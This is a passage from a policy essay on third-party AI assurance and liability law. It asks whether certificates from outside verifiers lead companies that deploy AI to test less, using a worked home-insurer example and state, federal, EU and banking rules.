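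There may be few certificates to rely on for now. According to the study, demand for third-party AI assurance has lagged behind supply. It recommends encouraging deployers to rely on assurance and tailoring standards to particular industries and uses. Relying on assurance is reasonable if it covers the deployer's own use. An auditor interviewed for the study thought that outside assurance could not become robust until companies had made some progress in checking their own models, which suggests that the two kinds of work depend on each other.

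All this evidence comes from people who provide assurance or work closely with those who do. Several thought their own organisation was the best one to set the standards or award the certificates. They know what customers ask for but may never learn which tests a customer cancels after receiving the report.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers that deploy automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote responsible for having those tools audited, even though other companies usually build them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that an employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates that it uses such a tool, and it can be fined if it doesn't meet these requirements.

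The company that sells the tool can hire an auditor, and employers can use the result instead of commissioning their own audit. Under the city's rules, an employer that already uses the tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' records only if it has given the auditor its own records too. An employer using the tool for the first time can rely on an audit that contains none of its own data.

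The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

Pooled records can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose a vendor's audit covers 10,000 women and 10,000 men, and the tool selects 40 per cent of each at every employer but one. That employer has 1,000 applicants of each sex, and the tool selects 40 per cent of the men but only 20 per cent of the women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.95 across the whole audit but 0.5 at that employer. The employer has contributed its records, as the rules require, but would not learn about the problem unless it calculated its own ratio.

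The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good candidates. A tool that picked people at random would have a ratio close to 1, so a good ratio doesn't show an employer that the tool works. For reasons like this, many of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed thought the audit was a poor guide to a tool's risks, though some saw the law as a useful start.

It is hard to use the law to study crowding out, because many employers may have had no audit to rely on. New York State's Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring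 law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

Even the count of 17 is uncertain. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, or it may not use such a tool. The 32 companies also may not represent all the city's employers.

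An employer that ignores the law and never obtains an audit cannot have cut its own testing because of one. For employers that comply, the useful comparison is between offices of the same company. If a national retailer reviewed its hiring tool's decisions equally often in New York and New Jersey before the law, and less often in New York afterwards, the audit would be a likely cause. This comparison works only if local offices decide how much to check, since a head-office policy would affect both states.

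### Model cards and downloads

An older study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), did compare behaviour before and after buyers received more information, although it measured adoption. It covered Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October 2022, about 43 per cent of nearly 75,000 models had a model card, and these models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. Popular models may attract better documentation, so the researchers ran an experiment.

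The researchers chose 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and a Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each, taking 40 minutes on average. They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. They compared the change in weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after with the change for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2 per cent, as they did in the comparison group. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29 per cent, while the comparison group showed no significant change.

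Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both batches and would have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, chance could explain much of the difference. The experiment provides some evidence that a fuller card attracts users, but the effect may be much smaller than 29 per cent.

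A fuller model card may change which companies use a model without leading any of them to test less, as in the example of the thirty weaker insurers. More downloads therefore do not mean that each user tests less.

Only 15.4 per cent of the 32,111 cards from that period had a section on evaluation, and 17.4 per cent had one on limitations, so the cards gave careful users little information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later examined 100 cards from the same site and found evaluation measures in more than 90 per cent, though only about 60 per cent described uses the model was unsuitable for. The samples are too different to show a trend. A clear statement that a model should not approve payments would be more useful to the home insurer than another benchmark score, because it would identify something to test.

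None of these studies measured a deployer's testing before and after its product gained a certificate. Researchers could adapt the model-card experiment by counting days of testing instead of downloads and comparing companies whose claims agent gained an AIUC-1 certificate with similar companies whose agent did not.

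## Laws and contract terms that reward or excuse testing

A deployer may test less even if it doesn't trust a certificate, if the law lets the certificate reduce what the deployer pays when something goes wrong. Laws and contracts can also lead deployers to test more, by requiring them to test or by protecting only those that do.

### What the home insurer would pay

Suppose a customer reports a slow leak to an insurer's AI assistant, which replies that the repair can wait until Monday. The kitchen ceiling collapses before then. Because the policy excludes slow leaks, the customer bears the loss unless a court makes someone else pay.

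Suppose mistakes like this cause $400,000 of damage a year if the insurer does no testing of its own. Testing the assistant and fixing the faults costs $90,000 a year and halves the damage. The testing is worth doing because it prevents $200,000 of damage, but the insurer compares the cost of testing only with the damage it expects to pay for. Some customers never sue, others settle for small sums, and the model's provider may pay a share.

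Let H be the yearly damage without testing and h the damage with it. Let S be the share the insurer pays if it has not tested, s the share if it has, and c the cost of testing. The insurer saves money by testing when

S·H − s·h > c

The table applies this to four legal rules, with assumed shares.

| Effect of the certificate | Insurer's share if it doesn't test | Share if it tests | Yearly cost without testing | Yearly cost with testing | Cheaper choice |
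| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 60% | $240,000 | $210,000 | Test |
| Bars the claim | 0% | 0% | $0 | $90,000 | Don't test |
| Counts as evidence of care, whatever the insurer did itself | 40% | 40% | $160,000 | $170,000 | Don't test |
| Counts as evidence of care, alongside the insurer's own testing | 50% | 30% | $200,000 | $150,000 | Test |

The last two rows could describe the same statute. The insurer does better to skip its own tests if a jury treats the provider's certificate as enough, but does better to test if the jury also considers what the insurer did. The first row probably understates the reason to test, because a court deciding whether the insurer was negligent might count the insurer's testing in its favour with or without a certificate.

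The rule matters most for expensive tests. A $90,000 test pays for itself only if the insurer bears at least 45 per cent of the damage. If an equally effective test cost $10,000, a share of 5 per cent would be enough. The insurer might run the $10,000 test even if all claims were barred, since flooded customers tend to change insurers.

Protecting only the provider from customers' lawsuits could make the insurer test more, because customers may seek more from the insurer instead. If the insurer's share rose from 60 to 75 per cent, testing would save it $150,000 rather than $120,000. The provider would then have less reason to make the model safe. Contracts could offset some of these effects, for example if the insurer had already agreed to cover the provider's losses.

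In American law, some certificates already bar claims. Depp's *Certified Uncertain* describes how the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* stopped patients from suing over the design and labelling of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration had approved before sale. Depp also cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2026), which found that lawsuits against medical-device firms temporarily reduced their new products but prompted them to develop safer devices. This is some evidence that liability changes how much care firms take, although the study covered device makers, not the hospitals that used the devices.

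### How California's protection shrank

California's SB 813 went through three versions of legal protection in eighteen months. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application that a private body had certified. By May, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill instead created a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, so an injured person would have to prove otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called the bill's protection a "certification shield" for developers.

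The bill's original attraction was some protection from liability. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan by Fathom, the bill's sponsor, for companies to earn that protection by volunteering to meet a higher standard in an area such as children's safety. The bill stalled in 2025, and Fathom said it would come back with a different kind of protection.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The clause covers anyone sued over the "development, modification, or use" of AI, so it applies to deployers. Nobody has to hire a verifier, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

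The clause doesn't specify whose audit counts. The home insurer might show a court an audit of the provider's model, and the customer's lawyer could reply that nobody audited the assistant. An audit could also hurt the insurer if it described a weakness that the insurer then ignored. A deployer that expects courts to read audits this closely has a reason to read them too. California could end up in either of the last two rows of the table, depending on how its judges and juries decide.

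The answer will take time because the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. McNerney, and the state has until the start of 2028 to decide how to choose verifiers. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

A 2025 California law, described in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, had already barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that somebody else was more at fault, so the insurer can try to show that the provider should pay a larger share.

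### Connecticut's pilot and Ohio's bill

Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) sets up a pilot programme that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The state may approve up to five independent verification organisations to check AI models. Each must say which harms it covers, what level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure the risk.

A company can use the resulting certificate as evidence only when a private party sues for personal injury or property damage within the scope the state approved. The certificate has no effect when the attorney general or a state agency brings a case. A company also loses the benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

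These limits give the home insurer much less reason to rely on a certificate. A certificate might count if the assistant's advice about a water leak lets a house flood, because the damage is to property. If the assistant wrongly refuses a claim, the customer's loss probably falls outside the rule because it is financial. A customer data breach would also fall outside it, even though verifiers may assess privacy risks. The Act does not expressly address whether a deployer can use a certificate that its provider obtained for the underlying model.

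Ohio's House Bill 628 would go much further. It would create a presumption against liability for injury or property damage if a licensed verifier had checked the AI for the risk that caused the harm (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). An injured person could overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil cases usually require. The evidence would have to show that the defendant caused the injury by doing something on a fixed list, which includes reckless misconduct, misleading the verifier, hiding new risks and breaking a condition of the certificate.

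Ordinary carelessness is not on that list. Suppose the insurer's assistant qualified for the presumption, but the insurer had never tested it with a question about a leak. A customer whose ceiling fell in could prove that a careful company would have run that test and still lose, unless the omission was reckless or broke one of the verifier's conditions. The presumption would cover both developers and deployers of verified AI, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission.

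The law's effect on testing therefore depends heavily on the verifier's conditions. Maisva notes that a verifier's plan must set technical and operational requirements for developers or deployers, including ongoing risk monitoring. If the verifier required the insurer to test its own assistant, the insurer could lose its protection by skipping those tests. But the law would reward the insurer just for having a written policy if that was all the verifier required.

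Ohio's attorney general would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if AI it had approved caused a material harm of the kind it was licensed to prevent, though the verifier might be allowed to correct the problem first. In Connecticut, revocation is optional, and a harmful incident counts only if it reflects a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. Ohio's rule gives verifiers more reason to be strict, but it could also discourage them from checking the risky products that buyers would most want help with.

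The Ohio bill was still in a House committee in May 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*.

### Rules for the largest developers

Other measures require scrutiny instead of offering protection to developers who volunteer for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) summarises Illinois's SB 315, which requires companies that develop large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor reports on whether the developer followed the law and how well its internal controls work, and the developer publishes a summary. Illinois has since enacted the bill, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has told a state commission to study the licensing of verifiers.

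Schwab points out in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that New York's law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to use any. A deployer who sees outside assessment described in a safety document might assume that the law required a thorough assessment.

At the federal level, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, but not how an insurance assistant handles leaks.

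The summary of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) describes no protection from lawsuits for developers, but the Act would protect licensed verifiers. Nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This might persuade more firms to become verifiers, since a single lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt one. It would also remove a reason for verifiers to be careful at the point where deployers depend on them most.

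The Act would stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audit rules on developers, but states could still regulate how deployers use AI. The bill was still with House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

| Measure | Status | Who gets checked | Legal protection | Does it reach deployers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | Law, from January 2027 | Developers or deployers that volunteer | An audit is relevant evidence | Yes |
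| Connecticut pilot | Law, from October 2027 | AI models whose owners volunteer | A certificate is evidence in some private lawsuits | Unclear if only the provider's model has the certificate |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | Models and applications whose owners volunteer | Presumption against liability | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large frontier developers | None in the committee's summary | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Nobody has to be | None described by Schwab | No |
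| Virginia HB 797 | Law ordering a study | Nobody yet | None yet | Not yet settled |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | The very largest developers | Immunity for verifiers | No, but states could still regulate deployers |

### Is legal protection a good reward?

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that AI companies would volunteer for verification to earn "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it". The point about clarity is partly persuasive, because a home insurer today can't know how much testing a court would consider reasonable. If a standard specified testing fifty realistic leaks before launch, the insurer might run those tests, whereas under a vague duty to be careful it would only discuss the risk and write it up.

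In the California committee's analysis, the Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, argues that a higher voluntary standard would let developers show that they had exceeded the legal minimum. That gives a developer a reason to improve its model, but the insurer still would not know which of its own tests it could skip.

In an essay published by the Committee for Justice, Depp opposes making any evaluation an automatic defence. Depp argues that no finite set of tests can predict how a changing model will behave with every user and tool, and that approved firms and their customers may "treat a government license as a warranty". Jurors could make the same mistake. California must publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any AI system, but a juror may never see it.

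Depp proposes that liability follow control and fault, so a hospital that used AI outside its specified conditions would be treated differently from a developer that had misrepresented its tests. In the leak example, the provider controls how the model reads English and the insurer controls what the assistant knows about burst pipes, so each would have a reason to test its own part. But it is hard to prove who was at fault when both parts contributed, and a customer with a ruined kitchen may not be able to afford the experts.

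Business groups raise more practical objections. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warns in the California committee's analysis that states could define best practice in incompatible ways. A deployer in several states might then hold certificates with different scopes and have to work out where each one counted. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the small commission in an earlier version of SB 813 could write standards for fields as different as health care and finance. The final law dropped the commission and relies on a state agency and working groups. AI Frontiers' complaint that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers still applies, since the law allows this arrangement as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

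Connecticut must evaluate its pilot by the end of 2028, which could produce useful evidence. The Act suggests looking at whether verification reduced harm, how many companies took part and how it affected innovation, but does not mention deployers' own testing. If the evaluators also surveyed deployers before October 2027 and again a year later, they could see whether deployers of newly certified models had cut their testing more than deployers of other models. Companies will volunteer for the pilot, so the groups would differ in other ways too, but this would still be better than a single survey.

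### The European Union's separate duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, and a company can have more than one role. A company is the provider of an AI system if it develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. So a European insurer that built its own assistant would be both the provider and the deployer of that system, while the company that trained the underlying model would be the provider of a general-purpose model.

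The model's provider has to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The minimum list includes the tasks the model is meant for, the uses its provider forbids, the inputs it accepts and how to connect it to other software. The insurer would learn, for example, how long a policy document the model can read at once. The list does not include safety test results, which for the most capable models go in a separate file that regulators can request. Providers of these models also have further duties, which in Depp's summary include adversarial testing, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents.

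The Act imposes further duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that set prices or assess risks for life and health insurance. The provider must test the system and supply instructions for using it. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious incidents. The deployer keeps these duties even if the provider has proved that the system complies. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties as well.

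Home insurance isn't on the high-risk list, so most of these requirements probably wouldn't apply to the claims assistant. The insurer would mainly have to make sure customers knew they were talking to a machine. The Act therefore protects against crowding out in a life insurer's pricing system, but much less in an assistant that might give bad advice on leaks.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act originally set most high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Deployers may therefore have to comply later than the original date.

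### What regulators told banks about bought models

American bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Banks use models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and often buy these models from companies that keep the details secret. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should manage the risk that a model is wrong.

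Under the guidance, banks were to apply the same principles to models they bought as to models they built. The vendor was to supply evidence of how it had built and tested the model and explain its limits. The bank was to validate its own use of the model. If it could not see the code, it could vary the inputs to see whether the results made sense, or compare the model with another one. It also had to justify any changes it made to the model to suit its business, and keep comparing the model's predictions with what happened to its own customers.

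Suppose a vendor's model predicts that 2 per cent of a bank's borrowers will default, but 3 per cent do. If the model was accurate for the vendor's other customers, a certificate based on their records would not have revealed the problem, but the bank can find it using records it already holds.

SR 11-7 came close to directly prohibiting crowding out, because it treated the vendor's evidence as material for the bank's own validation. FedRAMP, by contrast, directs agencies to presume that a shared security review is adequate. The difference is partly justified, because a data centre's locks protect every agency equally, while the accuracy of a model that predicts loan defaults depends heavily on who is borrowing.

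Guidance lacks the force of law, though bank examiners can press a bank that ignores it. GAO's audits of cloud services also showed that written duties are easier to issue than to enforce. An insurance regulator that copied the rule for banks would need examiners who asked to see the insurer's test results, not just its testing policy.

### Terms that could keep buyers testing

A certificate's own terms can also encourage deployers to test, and the simplest such term is a stated scope. Ohio's bill would require the state to name the risks, and any market segments, that each verifier may check, and a FRONTIER Act report would have to describe its scope, methods and limitations. The scope should also name the exact version, filters, instructions and tools that the verifier tested. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes the difficulty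 of predicting how people will use an AI system in different settings, so a certificate that claims to cover every use deserves little trust.

A printed scope helps only buyers who read it, and quite a few of DeepDelver's large customers never opened the report. Under Connecticut's law, a certificate doesn't help a company in court if the company relied on it outside its scope, so the company's lawyers at least have a reason to read the scope.

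Expiry rules address changes that occur after verification. Connecticut's verifiers must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in its training data, intended use or deployment context. A FRONTIER Act verifier would have to report within seven days of deciding that new information had invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

Expiry has two weaknesses. First, frequent updates could leave a product uncertified much of the time. If a provider made a material change every eight weeks, about as often as DeepSeek has released new versions, and reassessment took a month, the certificate would be out of date roughly half the time, and buyers might learn to ignore the gaps. Second, the customer's own changes may go unnoticed. Connecticut's rule applies when the company in the programme makes the change. If that company is the model's provider, it may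 never learn that the insurer has added a payment tool to its assistant.

A list of customer duties would cover that gap by including a duty to retest whenever the insurer adds a tool. SOC 2 reports already contain such lists, but GAO's findings suggest that a list alone often isn't enough. Customers would have more reason to perform the duties if their legal protection depended on it. In the earlier example of $400,000 in damage, a presumption like Ohio's might cut the insurer's share from 60 to 10 per cent, but only if it carried out $90,000 of listed tests. It would pay $240,000 if it skipped the tests and $110,000 if it ran them ($90,000 for testing and $20,000 for its share of the remaining damage). Testing would therefore save it $130,000, compared with $30,000 if there were no certificate.

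The insurer would then have little reason to go beyond the list. An extra test that cost $20,000 and prevented another $100,000 of damage would save the insurer only $10,000, so the insurer would not run it. With a 60 per cent share of the damage, the insurer would have saved $60,000 from the same test. Customers would also bear more of the remaining damage. The list in a conditional shield therefore needs to include tests on the deployer's own documents and tools.

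Verifiers could also give customers their tests to reuse. The home insurer could take a verifier's test conversations about household emergencies, replace the general answers with ones that fit its own policies, and run them on the finished assistant. Including reusable tests with a certificate would encourage buyers to do their own testing, which most certificates give them a reason to stop. It would also lower the cost. If the insurer's bill fell from $90,000 to $60,000, testing would pay whenever the insurer bore more than 30 per cent of the damage, instead of 45 per cent.

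Singapore's pilot suggests that giving customers test cases would meet a real need, because most of its participants had trouble finding suitable ones. Running the cases is often cheap by comparison, as it was in the *Mind the GAP* experiment. The main danger is that providers would train their models on any widely circulated test, and the models would then pass it without becoming safer. A verifier could keep some tests secret and give customers the rest, with instructions for writing new ones about their own pipes and policies.
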